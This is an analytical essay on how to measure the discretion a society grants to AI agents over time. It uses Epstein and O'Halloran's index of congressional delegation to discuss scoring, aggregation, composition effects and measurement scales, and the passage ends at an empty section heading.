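# Measuring how much discretion a society gives to AI agents over time

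## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. The people and organisations that set up agents give them very different amounts of freedom. Suppose one firm has an agent sort incoming email into folders. The agent can move a message but cannot answer or delete it. Another firm gives an agent a brokerage account and lets it buy and sell shares as it judges best, up to a daily limit. Most people would agree that the second firm has delegated more to AI, but they would struggle to say how much more.

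The claim that a whole society delegated more to AI this year than last could refer to several different events. Ten thousand more firms may have installed email sorters. Perhaps nobody has installed anything, but the trading firm has removed its daily limit. Or the rules may be unchanged, but the agent now trades in a market where a mistake costs ten times as much. A single number can easily obscure which of these changes took place.

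The *principal* is the person, firm or public body that an agent acts for, here the email firm or the trading firm. A *deployment* is one agent set up by one principal for one purpose, so the email sorter is one deployment whether it files ten messages a day or ten thousand. *Discretion* is the freedom a principal gives a delegate to make decisions, minus the limits placed on that freedom. The trading agent's discretion is its freedom to pick shares, minus what the daily limit or a list of forbidden stocks rules out.

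Adding deployments together requires giving each a *weight*, a number for how much it counts. One trading agent might count as much as a thousand email sorters because its mistakes cost more. *Average discretion* is the weighted mean of the scores in a period. It describes how freely the typical deployment may act, and it rises when firms loosen the rules on agents they already run. *Total discretion* is the weighted sum, which also grows when there are more deployments. Ten thousand new email sorters, each with a low score, would raise the total and lower the average.

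Trading also shows why the score must measure only an agent's freedom to decide, while the weights account for the money involved. Conventional trading programs operate at great scale, but they rigidly execute strategies that people wrote in advance. For that reason, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats the programs as having little autonomy and a market full of them as a society of the firms that run them. Such a program would score near zero on discretion, even if it carried a large weight.

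### Why people want such a series

Part of the demand comes from a theory about how people could lose influence without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI once AI makes them faster or better, and those that refuse fall behind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a "gradual, compounding accumulation of local (and often rational) delegations". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attacks the mechanisms the theory assumes. A series on discretion could show whether the handovers are accumulating, but not whether they end in catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest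 collecting roughly this kind of data, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending, but they give no values. They also concede that many social systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

The other source of demand is a public dispute. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued earlier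 that month that people should keep agency over the future. Amodei replied the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI governing a society from AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's distinction matters for measurement because an indicator built from deployments would mostly count agents completing tasks, which he accepts within limits. The fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that enough such tasks add up to the loss of control he rejects.

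### Capability, use, discretion and influence

People arguing about delegation easily confuse what AI could do, how much people use it, how much it is allowed to decide, and how much it actually determines. The indicator here concerns how much AI is allowed to decide. The other three can change while it stays the same, and the evidence for them comes from different sources.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) have already estimated capability worldwide in *The Delegation Divide*. They had two language models rate 18,796 task descriptions from an American occupational database by how much of each task an agent could take over, and weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. By their estimate, agents could take over at least part of the work in 35.2% of the world's task time, and all of it in 2.5%. The ratings cover what was technically feasible in October 2026, not what employers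 do or what the law allows. For example, a model can speed up the writing of a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign. They treat their figure as an upper bound on delegation, but it is not quite an upper bound on discretion, because a careless firm can grant an agent authority over work that the agent does badly.

There is good data on AI use over time, at least in the United States, where Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* draws on repeated, nationally representative surveys. In August 2026, 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and its use took up 5.3% of all work hours. But those hours can include work in which the AI has no discretion, such as when a lawyer has a chatbot draft every letter and then rewrites each line.

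Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tried to infer how autonomously businesses use AI from the records of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Sunday's share of the week's tokens, the small units of text in which providers count AI usage, fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. That may be true, but the weekly pattern is weak evidence for it. As a reader pointed out under the article, incoming work also arrives mostly on weekdays, so an agent that closed every customer ticket with no person involved would also use fewer tokens on Sundays.

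Discretion depends on what an agent is permitted to do in a particular deployment, so a score for the product cannot measure it. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) includes an index of the autonomy that AI products make available, which averages eight component scores for each product. Microsoft's Copilot Studio agents score 0.816 and a medical documentation AI scores 0.488. These figures describe what a configuration permits or supports, not how much work users then hand over. A firm could build an agent in Copilot Studio and give it almost no discretion by requiring human sign-off at every step.

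Researchers also rate *autonomy*, meaning how far an agent acts without its user's involvement. Autonomy is easy to mistake for discretion, and *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, explicitly warns against equating it with delegated decision authority. An agent that follows a fixed checklist for six hours without asking a question has high autonomy and low discretion. Another may have authority over a whole purchasing budget and still check with its principal before most orders, though no rule obliges it to. Capability adds to the confusion because most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

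Influence is the hardest of these to observe. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) opens with a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer who studies a risk score and a procurement director who reads a ranked list of suppliers. Each of them approves the final decision, so a score based on formal permissions would be very low for the AI. Yet the recruiter may never look at the candidates the system left off. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use the term *AI agenda control* for cases where AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. Their model also covers cases where fewer people hold decision-making roles, and cases where AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. A discretion score would capture this last change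 but mostly miss agenda control.

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) include influence in their definition of delegation. In their account, delegation occurs when a person carries an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or reduced thought. Rubber-stamping an AI's recommendation therefore counts as delegation, regardless of who holds formal authority. The paper also finds too little evidence to determine how widespread this behaviour is, because most studies examine intentions, adoption or self-reported use rather than observing people rely on AI in consequential decisions.

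That difficulty is a practical reason to measure discretion instead. Permissions are often recorded in settings, contracts and approval rules, while deference usually is not. But discretion on paper understates influence wherever approval has become a formality. A constant understatement would matter less, because the series could still show the trend. If busy reviewers approve a little more each year without checking it, however, the series could stay flat while influence grows. Discretion on paper can also overstate influence, when a firm grants an agent wide powers that the agent never uses.

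### What exists already

As of early December 2026, no published series measures how much discretion AI deployments have across a whole society. Moon and Boudreaux found in April that there were no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and current indices do not fill this gap.

The closest measure is thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve*, a small open-source project that combines indicators from nine domains, including content moderation, credit and hiring, into a score from 0 to 100. The score was 45.8 for the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025. It is based on adoption surveys, platform disclosures and other proxies, and the project does not score individual deployments. The project describes the score as an estimate of AI influence and delegated workflow share, so it could rise because AI is used more widely, even if what each system may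 decide stays the same.

Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026), a monthly composite from a website on AI governance, combines still more factors. It gives separate weights to what AI can do, what it does on its own, how much people rely on it, the damage it has caused, and money and compute. The index stood at 40.5 out of 100 for October. On the published weights, money and compute accounted for more than a third of that month's rise, before a deduction for AI rules in force. A society could therefore raise this index by building data centres, without giving agents any more discretion. The dashboard *Tracking AI Influence*, inspired by the gradual disempowerment argument, avoids this problem by reporting separate indicators, but provides no overall series.

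More direct figures exist for AI companies themselves, a small part of society. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, split the handover of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop, so leading the work does not mean having final authority over it. The figures cannot be combined across firms, because each company chooses what to disclose, when to disclose it and which metrics to use.

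A long series of this kind does exist for human delegates. The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran scored 257 American laws for how much freedom each gave the executive and plotted the average across the postwar decades.

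## How Epstein and O'Halloran turned 257 laws into a postwar trend

The series began as evidence in a constitutional argument. The American constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, and supporters of the *nondelegation doctrine* want courts to strike down laws that pass too much of that power to the president and the agencies. They assume that Congress hands over authority freely and then takes little interest in how agencies use it. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) disagreed in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*. They argued that legislators who want to be re-elected delegate the subjects that Congress handles badly, such as airline safety, which takes expertise and brings politicians little except blame after a crash. Legislators keep subjects such as tax, where writing the details themselves lets them reward particular industries. If Epstein and O'Halloran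 were right, discretion should rise and fall with politics instead of growing without limit. To test that prediction, they needed a numerical measure of the discretion in each law.

### From a law to a score

The index covers only major federal statutes. The political scientist David Mayhew had listed 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990 to check whether Congress passes fewer of them when the two parties share control of government. Epstein and O'Halloran started with his list and added the important laws of 1991 and 1992. They then removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws with inadequate summaries, which left 257 laws, or between five and six a year.

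Epstein and O'Halloran worked from summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that reports on Congress, rather than from the statutes themselves. Each summary breaks a law into its major provisions, which number 45 on average and range from one to 674. A coder marked every provision that gives the executive real authority over policy. The *delegation ratio*, r, is the number of marked provisions divided by the total. In the 1997 manuscript of their book *Delegating Powers*, they work through the Trade Agreements Act of 1979. It has 59 major provisions, 24 of which delegate authority, so r = 24/59, or about 0.41.

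The coder then looks for fourteen kinds of limit on how the executive may use its authority. The table lists them in order of how often they appear in the 257 laws.

| Kind of limit | What the coder looks for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | Procedures beyond those that bind all agencies | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | Reports the agency must make on its rulemaking | 55% |
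| Time limits | An expiry date on the authority | 50% |
| Spending limits | A cap on what the agency may allocate to an activity | 50% |
| Exemptions | Groups or products outside the rules for some period | 46% |
| Appointment limits | Limits on appointments beyond Senate consent | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | A duty to consult others before a final decision | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | A way for people harmed by a decision to appeal | 26% |
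| Compensations | Extra time or concessions for groups that bear costs | 16% |
| Legislative veto | A power for Congress to cancel a regulation afterwards | 13% |
| Legislative action required | Approval by Congress before a decision takes effect | 12% |
| Public hearings | An explicit duty to hold them | 12% |
| Executive action required | Approval by the president or another agency | 11% |
| Direct oversight | Review by an outsider, such as an audit | 7% |

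The *constraint ratio*, f, is the number of kinds found in the law divided by fourteen. The Trade Agreements Act contains seven, so f = 7/14 = 0.5. The *discretion index*, d, combines the two ratios:

d = r × (1 − f)

For the Trade Agreements Act, this gives 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.20. A law scores 0 if it delegates nothing, however many procedures it contains, and scores 1 only if every provision delegates and the coder finds no limits.

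The multiplication keeps discretion scores from falling below zero. Across the 257 laws the delegation ratio averages 28.4% and the constraint ratio averages 31.0%, so simply subtracting the second from the first would give the average law a negative score. The multiplication also has to be done separately for each law. Multiplying the averages gives 19.6%, but the mean of the 257 separate scores is 18.3%, because laws that delegate more also tend to contain more kinds of limit. An index for AI agents would likewise need both numbers for each deployment. If one survey found how many powers firms give their agents and another found how many limits they impose, nobody could combine the two averages into a discretion score.

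The crudest step is counting all fourteen kinds of limit equally. A duty to file reports lowers the score by one fourteenth of r, the same as a rule that Congress must approve a decision before it takes effect. Yet an agency that needs approval for every decision has very little freedom, while one that must report has almost as much as before. If the formula were applied unchanged to AI agents, an agent whose only limit was human sign-off on every action would keep 93% of the score it would have with no limits. A fixed list of limits can also go out of date. The Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, and after that a veto clause no longer bound an agency in the way the index implies.

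Epstein and O'Halloran set out the index in *Data and Postwar Trends*, a chapter of *Delegating Powers*. They concede that the scores depend to some extent on individual judgment, which they tried to limit with written coding rules. The highest and lowest scores look broadly sensible. The twenty-five laws that score 0 are mostly about taxes, social security and the minimum wage, where Congress writes the figures into the statute. They include the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, which has 71 major provisions. Laws on defence, health and the environment tend to score high.

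However, the summaries miss some details. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, checked the text of one law at each end of the scale. The Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 scores 0, although it let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacant government posts between agencies where he thought it necessary or appropriate. A 1961 appropriation of $500 million for development in Latin America scores 1, although the statute ruled out loans at excessive interest rates and a Senate committee demanded, in its report, accounts of the loans twice a year. The interest rule would not count even if the summary included it, because none of the fourteen kinds covers limits on the substance of a decision. The demand for accounts would count if coders read committee reports, but it would lower the score only from 1 to 0.93. Errors of this size would not distort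 an average over decades unless the summaries became more or less thorough over time.

### The trend and the argument built on it

The average over the whole period is 18.8% in the manuscript, slightly above the 18.3% in the published article for the same number of laws. Discretion was highest in the 1960s, when Congress created the Great Society social programmes, averaging 25.5%. It then declined and was low through the 1980s. Only nine laws in the whole set score above 0.5.

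Epstein and O'Halloran split the trend into the delegation ratio, which stayed roughly flat over the period, and the constraint ratio, which rose. By their figures, Congress gave agencies authority in about the same share of provisions as before but attached more kinds of limit. They find this unsurprising because government was doing more work, and more complex work, while the number of legislators stayed the same. Members of Congress could no longer watch every agency themselves, so they wrote laws that brought in courts, interest groups and other officials to help. The number of major provisions per law also rose, which greatly affects how to interpret the two ratios.

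Epstein and O'Halloran concluded from this evidence that fears of a runaway bureaucracy were overblown. They suggest that writers who raised the alarm in the late 1960s had some reason to, because discretion was then near its peak. Those writers expected delegation to keep growing, but discretion declined.

The index does vary with politics as Epstein and O'Halloran's theory predicts. After controlling for the committee that handled each law and the complexity of its subject, they found that discretion was about four percentage points lower under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress. That is a large effect relative to the average of 18%. Bolton and Thrower found the same pattern using a measure based on budgets instead of major laws. In their fullest model, agencies had about 16% less discretion when the president's opponents controlled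 the chamber that set the terms of the agencies' funding.

This is good evidence that the index measures something real, but much weaker evidence for the downward trend. A measure can rank the laws of one year correctly and still drift over the decades as the form of laws changes, so the trend needs separate tests.

### How few laws stand behind each year

Each point on the published graph is the simple average of the scores for that year's major laws, and some years have very few. In 1953, Congress passed only one law on Mayhew's list, the Submerged Lands Act. That law delegated nothing, so the figure for 1953 is 0, which doesn't mean that agencies were powerless that year.

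The 1969 peak is just as fragile, because it depends on one law, that year's Selective Service Amendments Act. The act has a single provision, which delegates authority without any listed limit, so it scores 1. Without the act, the 1969 average falls to 17.7%, below the average for the whole period.

Individual scores have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If each year's laws were random draws from the full set, an average of five or six of them would have a standard error of roughly seven points. A jump of that size from one year to the next is therefore almost no evidence of a real change. A decade has about 56 laws on average, which lowers the standard error to about two points, so chance alone does not easily explain the high figure for the 1960s.

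Even so, a few extreme laws contribute a lot to that decade's average. Six of the nine laws that score above 0.5 date from the 1960s, including both with perfect scores. An unweighted average gives the one-provision Selective Service law the same influence as the Internal Revenue Code. Across the whole period, 25.6% of all major provisions delegate authority, compared with an average of 28.4% when each law counts once, so shorter laws tend to have higher ratios. Weighting laws by importance might change the results further. Plotting the median ratio for each decade would be a simple first check, since a few perfect scores cannot move a median very far.

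The mix of subjects can also distort the trend. Tax laws score near 0 and environmental laws score high, so a decade in which Congress passed more tax laws would show lower average discretion even if Congress treated each subject exactly as before. Comparing environmental laws with earlier environmental laws, and tax laws with earlier tax laws, would rule this out. Bolton and Thrower make a related complaint, that one-off major laws are hard to compare across time because they differ in so many other ways.

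### Why longer laws look more constrained

The index records whether each kind of limit appears in a law, not how often. Bolton and Thrower point out that a law with a hundred time limits therefore counts as less constraining than one with a single time limit and a single reporting requirement. They conclude that the index probably understates how much Congress constrains agencies.

The same rule can also create a false trend, for a reason that neither pair of researchers gives. Suppose each provision of a law independently has a 1% chance of containing a time limit. The chance that a law with n provisions contains at least one is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 provisions and 63% for 100. The longer law is far more likely to count as constrained, even though each of its provisions is no more likely to contain a time limit.

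If all fourteen kinds behave this way and the delegation ratio stays at its actual average of 28.4%, the expected constraint ratio rises from 18% in the short law to 63% in the long one, and the discretion index falls from about 0.23 to about 0.10. Measured discretion more than halves, although only the length of the law has changed. Epstein and O'Halloran reported the same pattern of a flat delegation ratio, a rising constraint ratio and falling discretion for a period in which laws were getting longer.

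This does not prove that their trend is an artefact. The 1% figure is an assumption, though a plausible one, since it implies a constraint ratio of 36% for a law with 45 provisions and the actual average is 31%. Some limits also don't depend on a law's length. A clause that ends a programme after five years appears once, whether the law has ten provisions or three hundred. And Congress may have become stricter, as Epstein and O'Halloran believe. Comparing laws of similar length from different decades would test this, and it needs no new data because the coders recorded the number of provisions in every law. Until someone does that, the rise in constraints is poor evidence that agencies had less freedom.

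An index of AI agents would soon run into the same problem. An agent with forty tools has more settings than an agent with three, so a coder is more likely to find a spending cap or an approval rule among them. Agents would therefore appear to come under tighter control as they gained tools. Coders can avoid this by recording which limits apply to which powers. If an agent needs approval to send money but not to send email, the approval rule should lower its score for payments but not for email.

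### New grants and accumulated authority

The most serious problem with Epstein and O'Halloran's conclusion is that their series measures only the discretion Congress wrote into each year's major new laws. People who fear a runaway bureaucracy are worried about all the authority that agencies hold, most of which comes from earlier laws still in force.

The average discretion in new laws can fall while the total across all laws in force rises. Suppose Congress passes five major laws a year for ten years, each with a discretion score of 0.25, then five a year for another ten years, each scoring 0.15, and repeals none of them. The average for new laws falls by 40%, but the total for all laws in force rises by 60%, from 12.5 after the first decade to 20 after the second. A graph of the yearly average would correctly show Congress growing more cautious, even though agencies would have more discretion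 than ever.

The total can rise even if we count only new laws. Epstein and O'Halloran found that the share of provisions that delegate stayed about the same while laws became longer. At a ratio of 28%, a law with 20 provisions contains about six grants of authority, and a law with 100 provisions contains 28. So the typical major law probably delegated more powers at the end of the period than at the beginning, with more kinds of limit attached. Whether agencies gained freedom overall depends on how much those limits restrained them in practice, and we can't tell that from the index.

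Repeals could offset the growth, but as Bolton and Thrower note, a series of this kind cannot detect Congress taking discretion away. A new law that removes half of an agency's powers can score no lower than 0, the same as a law that delegates nothing.

A count of regulations gives some idea of how much agencies rely on older laws. In *The 2026 Unconstitutionality Index*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) counted 2,441 rules from federal agencies in 2025 and 133 new laws from Congress, or 18 rules for every law. The institute campaigns against regulation and treats the ratio as a sign that agencies have taken over the work of legislating. The ratio doesn't measure discretion, since a rule may settle a large policy question or just correct a form. But agencies write most rules under statutes from earlier years, so an index of that year's laws would miss them. The 2025 rule count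 was the lowest in modern records, which probably reflects how much agencies chose to regulate more than how much authority they had.

Authority also changes hands after Congress passes a law. Feinstein and Nou (2022) used more than forty years of notices in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, to trace how political appointees pass their legal powers down to career staff. Appointees rarely took the powers back. A score based on the original statute would stay the same, even though a different person now makes the decision.

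For AI agents, the equivalent mistake would be to score only the deployments that firms set up this year. An agent installed two years ago may still be running with its original permissions, or an administrator may have widened them with a few clicks. Such a change usually needs no formal approval and leaves no public record, unlike a change to a statute, which takes an act of Congress. Researchers would therefore have to return to the same deployments and score them again.

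### What later researchers measured instead

Instead of scoring discretion, Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, checked only whether each law delegated at all. They used a database of agencies' regulations and searches of the legal text to examine significant laws from 1947 to 2016. They found that more than 99% delegated something, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran had found no delegation in nearly 10% of their laws.

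Much of the difference comes from what each pair counted. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969 scores 0 on the discretion index. It banned cigarette advertising on radio and television and set the exact wording of the warning on each packet, but it also confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could make rules on tobacco advertising from July 1971 if it notified Congress first. The Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950 also scores 0, although it let the Treasury Secretary write whatever regulations he thought necessary to apply one of its subparagraphs. Clouser McCann and Shipan count such clauses as delegation. Epstein and O'Halloran were looking for major provisions that gave away authority over policy, so a coder could reasonably leave these clauses out.

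The broader test makes a poor time series. Once more than 99% of laws delegate, the figure can barely rise, however much authority later laws give away. A survey that asked firms only whether they use AI agents would have the same problem as adoption spread. The number of agencies that receive authority in each law did keep rising over the period, but it is hard to interpret. Six agencies may each act freely in their own field, or they may need one another's consent and have less freedom together than a single agency would.

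Bolton and Thrower tried to solve the problem of irregular major laws by using something Congress does every year. For each agency from 1980 to 2013, they divided the new money that Congress let it commit by the number of pages of instructions in the relevant committee report:

discretion = new budget authority ÷ pages of instructions

The typical figure was about $134 million per page, in 2009 dollars. Because the same agencies appear every year, the measure can fall as well as rise, and the comparison over time is much fairer. It leaves out spending that does not pass through the yearly process, such as most of Medicare. Its larger flaw for measuring AI agents is that it mixes freedom with scale. If Congress doubled an agency's budget and repeated last year's instructions word for word, the agency's measured discretion would double. An index of AI agents built this way would rise whenever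 firms gave agents more money to handle under the same rules.

Other researchers have built long series on a related question, the division of power between the US federal government and the states. Ann Bowman and George Krause coded the content of public laws and executive orders to produce a yearly measure of policy centralisation for 1947 to 1998. Like the discretion index, it tracks new enactments. In *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019) instead measured the existing level of centralisation. They scored each of 22 policy areas on a seven-point scale at ten-year intervals, regardless of the mix of old and new laws behind each score.

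Kincaid (2019) applied the method to the United States in *Dynamic De/Centralization in the United States, 1790–2010* and found slow but continual centralisation in every policy area, with a mild spurt in the 1930s and a much faster rise in the 1960s and 1970s. This does not contradict Epstein and O'Halloran, because power can move from the states to Washington without moving from Congress to the agencies. But it shows that researchers can score accumulated authority over two centuries if they judge each policy area as a whole instead of adding up laws.

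Ten-year intervals suit a federal constitution, where authority shifts slowly. They would be too long to be useful for AI agents, which can start leading far more of a company's work within six months, as Claude did in Anthropic's research in 2026.

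## Adding discretion scores into one number

Epstein and O'Halloran could average the scores of each year's few major laws. AI agents are far more numerous and differ enormously in importance, and some hand work to others. To combine the agents' scores into a single series, researchers have to choose a formula, and that choice can determine whether the series rises or falls.

### Three formulas

Let each deployment i have a discretion score dᵢ from 0 to 1 and a weight wᵢ. The weight may represent the stakes of the agent's decisions or the economic value of its work, and the formulas are the same either way:

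- Total discretion = Σ wᵢdᵢ
- Average discretion = Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ
- AI's share of all decisions = Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ W

The sign Σ means the sum over all AI deployments. W is the total weight of all decisions that anyone in the society makes, with or without AI.

The total shows how much decision-making people have handed to AI, and the average shows how freely AI may act within that work. Only the share shows what fraction of a society's decision-making AI has, which is closest to what people who fear gradual disempowerment want to know. If total discretion is 126, AI has 2.5% of the decision-making when W is 5,000 and 25% when W is 500.

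Nobody knows W. Researchers cannot agree on how many decisions go into a lunch, so they cannot expect to count the decisions in an economy. For years, a claim circulated in health research that people make more than 200 food decisions a day without noticing. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* traces the figure to flawed measurement. In the paper behind that article, *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, Mata, Hertwig and Claassen (2025) argue that existing theories of decision-making offer little guidance on how to define or measure such decisions. Someone who has soup for lunch may have made one decision, or separate decisions about when, where, what and how much to eat.

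The trend in the share would still be usable if W stayed roughly constant, because the share would then rise and fall with the total. But AI probably increases W. For example, a shop that used to charge everyone the same price might let an agent set a separate price for each customer. The agent then makes thousands of decisions that no person made before, so AI's share rises even though no decision has moved from a person to AI.

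An institution that already counts its decisions can measure the share made by AI. A lender, for example, knows how many loan applications it received and could record how many an AI system decided without a person. That would give AI's share of lending decisions at one firm, and perhaps across an industry, but not across a society.

### How the average can fall while every agent gains freedom

Suppose a society has only two kinds of AI agent, one that writes code and one that manages household finances. Agents of the same kind all have the same discretion score.

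| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of coding agents | 80 | 120 |
| Weight of finance agents | 20 | 180 |
| Score of coding agents | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score of finance agents | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total discretion | 40 + 4 = 44 | 72 + 54 = 126 |
| Average discretion | 44 ÷ 100 = 0.44 | 126 ÷ 300 = 0.42 |

Both kinds of agent have more freedom in the second year, and there is more of both kinds. Total discretion has almost tripled, but the average has fallen because finance agents, which have less freedom than the other kind, went from 20% of the weight to 60%. A newspaper that reported only the average could truthfully say that AI agents had less discretion than the year before, but this would mislead readers.

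A *composition effect* is a change in an average that comes from a changed mix of units. To separate it from the change within each kind, let sₖ be the share of the weight that belongs to kind k:

change in average = Σ (mean sₖ × change in dₖ) + Σ (mean dₖ × change in sₖ)

Each mean is the average of the values for the two years. Coding agents had a mean share of 0.6 and finance agents 0.4, and both scores rose by 0.1, so the first sum is 0.06 + 0.04 = +0.10. Coding agents had a mean score of 0.55 and their share fell by 40 percentage points, which contributes −0.22 to the second sum. Finance agents had a mean score of 0.25 and their share rose by 40 points, which contributes +0.10. The second sum, the composition effect, is therefore −0.12, and adding it to the first gives the observed change of −0.02.

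Using the first year's shares would give the same split here, but only because both scores rose by the same amount. If the finance score had risen from 0.2 to 0.4, the change within kinds would be +0.12 with the first year's shares and +0.16 with the second year's. Taking the mean of the two years' shares is a reasonable convention, and whoever publishes the series should state it.

The split also depends on how finely researchers divide the agents. "Household finance" could cover both an agent that sorts receipts and one that trades shares. If households switched from the first to the second, the finance score would rise without any household loosening a rule, and this would count as a change within a kind. Narrower categories reduce the problem but leave fewer agents in each one. New kinds of agent are also a problem because they have no score for the earlier year.

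One of these effects appears in real usage data for Anthropic's Claude, so a series should include an average with a fixed mix. With the first year's shares, the average in the invented example rises from 0.44 to 0.54, which correctly shows that comparable agents gained freedom.

### Whether the scores are quantities or only rankings

So far we have assumed that moving from 0.2 to 0.3 adds as much freedom as moving from 0.5 to 0.6. That may not be true, especially if the scores come from a language model that rates each agent from 1 to 10. An agent with an 8 probably has more freedom than one with a 4, but may not have twice as much.

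Suppose one firm has two agents that both score 5, and another has two that score 2 and 8. Both firms have a mean of 5. If only the order of the scores carries information, the rater could just as well have recorded their squares, which put the agents in the same order. The means are then 25 and 34, so the second firm appears to grant more discretion. With square roots, the means are 2.24 and 2.12, so the first firm appears to grant more.

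Measurement theorists therefore distinguish between types of scale. On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness ranking of minerals, only the order counts. An *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A *ratio* scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) calls a statement meaningful if switching to an equally good version of the scale cannot change whether it is true. Comparing means is meaningful on interval and ratio scales but not on ordinal ones, where researchers can compare medians instead.

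Adding up discretion scores requires a scale with a true zero as well as equal steps. If the zero were arbitrary, a rater could lower every score by 0.45, and the total in the two-year example would fall from −1 to −9 instead of rising from 44 to 126. A sensible zero for discretion is an agent that cannot decide anything.

The assumption of equal steps is harder to justify, and the fall in the example depends on it. The average still falls if the scores are squared or replaced by their square roots, but cubing them gives a tiny rise, from 0.1016 to 0.1026. The rise within each kind of agent, from 0.5 to 0.6 for coding and from 0.2 to 0.3 for finance, doesn't depend on the spacing, because any spacing keeps the scores in the same order. The median falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on any spacing, but it is a poor substitute for the mean here. It falls that far only because finance agents now make up more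 than half of the weight, and it would stay at 0.3 even if every coding agent gained complete freedom.

Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition* uses American happiness data to show that a strict ban on averaging ordinal scores would go too far. In the highest income group, 4% of people called themselves not very happy, compared with 13% in the lowest. The share who were fairly happy or less was 41% in the highest group and 68% in the lowest. The richer group has a smaller share of people at or below each cut-off, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*. Its average is therefore higher whatever numbers researchers assign to the answers, as long as happier answers get higher numbers. The two-year example doesn't meet this condition, because year 2 has fewer agents at the lowest score but more at or below 0.3.

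Even then, Larroulet Philippi argues that it can be enough to have some idea of how particular steps compare in size, so researchers do not need to believe that all steps are equal. In the example, if the other steps of 0.1 are equal, the average falls unless the step from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth more than one and a half times as much as each of them. Researchers could investigate whether it is. It might well be if coding agents moved from 0.5 to 0.6 because firms stopped reviewing their code before release.

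Coders would probably also need different rules for different kinds of work, and a point under one set of rules may not be worth the same as a point under another. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, which restates results published with Udo Ebert in 2004, uses Dutch pollution figures to show how averaging numbers in different units can mislead. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The mean of the two numbers falls from 258 to 255. But if phosphorus is measured in units a tenth of the size, the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650, although the pollution is the same.

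The same thing can happen to discretion. If the rules for finance agents had awarded twice as many points, their scores would be 0.4 and 0.6, and average discretion would rise from 0.48 to 0.60. Welsch shows that a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers instead of adding them, solves the problem for pollution. It would not work for discretion, because a single agent with a score of 0 would make the whole index 0. Welsch's fallback is more useful here. It involves calculating many versions of an index with different scales and formulas, and reporting how many rise.

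### Counting decisions instead of rating agents

Counting decisions avoids most of these difficulties. Let d be the fraction of an agent's decisions that it may make without approval, and let w be the number of decisions. In the first year of the example, agents then face 100 decisions and make 44 of them without approval. In the second year they face 300 and make 126 without approval. There is no reason to square or cube these figures, because they already count decisions. Epstein and O'Halloran's delegation ratio is a similar count.

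This is a good reply to the objection about scales, and a reason to use counted measures wherever records allow. But the composition effect remains, as the percentage still falls from 44 to 42. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one decision, which is the lunch problem again. And in a plain count, renaming a variable counts as much as moving a family's savings. Weighting each decision by its stakes would correct this, but the weights would have to be real quantities, so that a decision weighted 50 matters fifty times as much as one weighted 1.

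### What democracy indices show about combining parts

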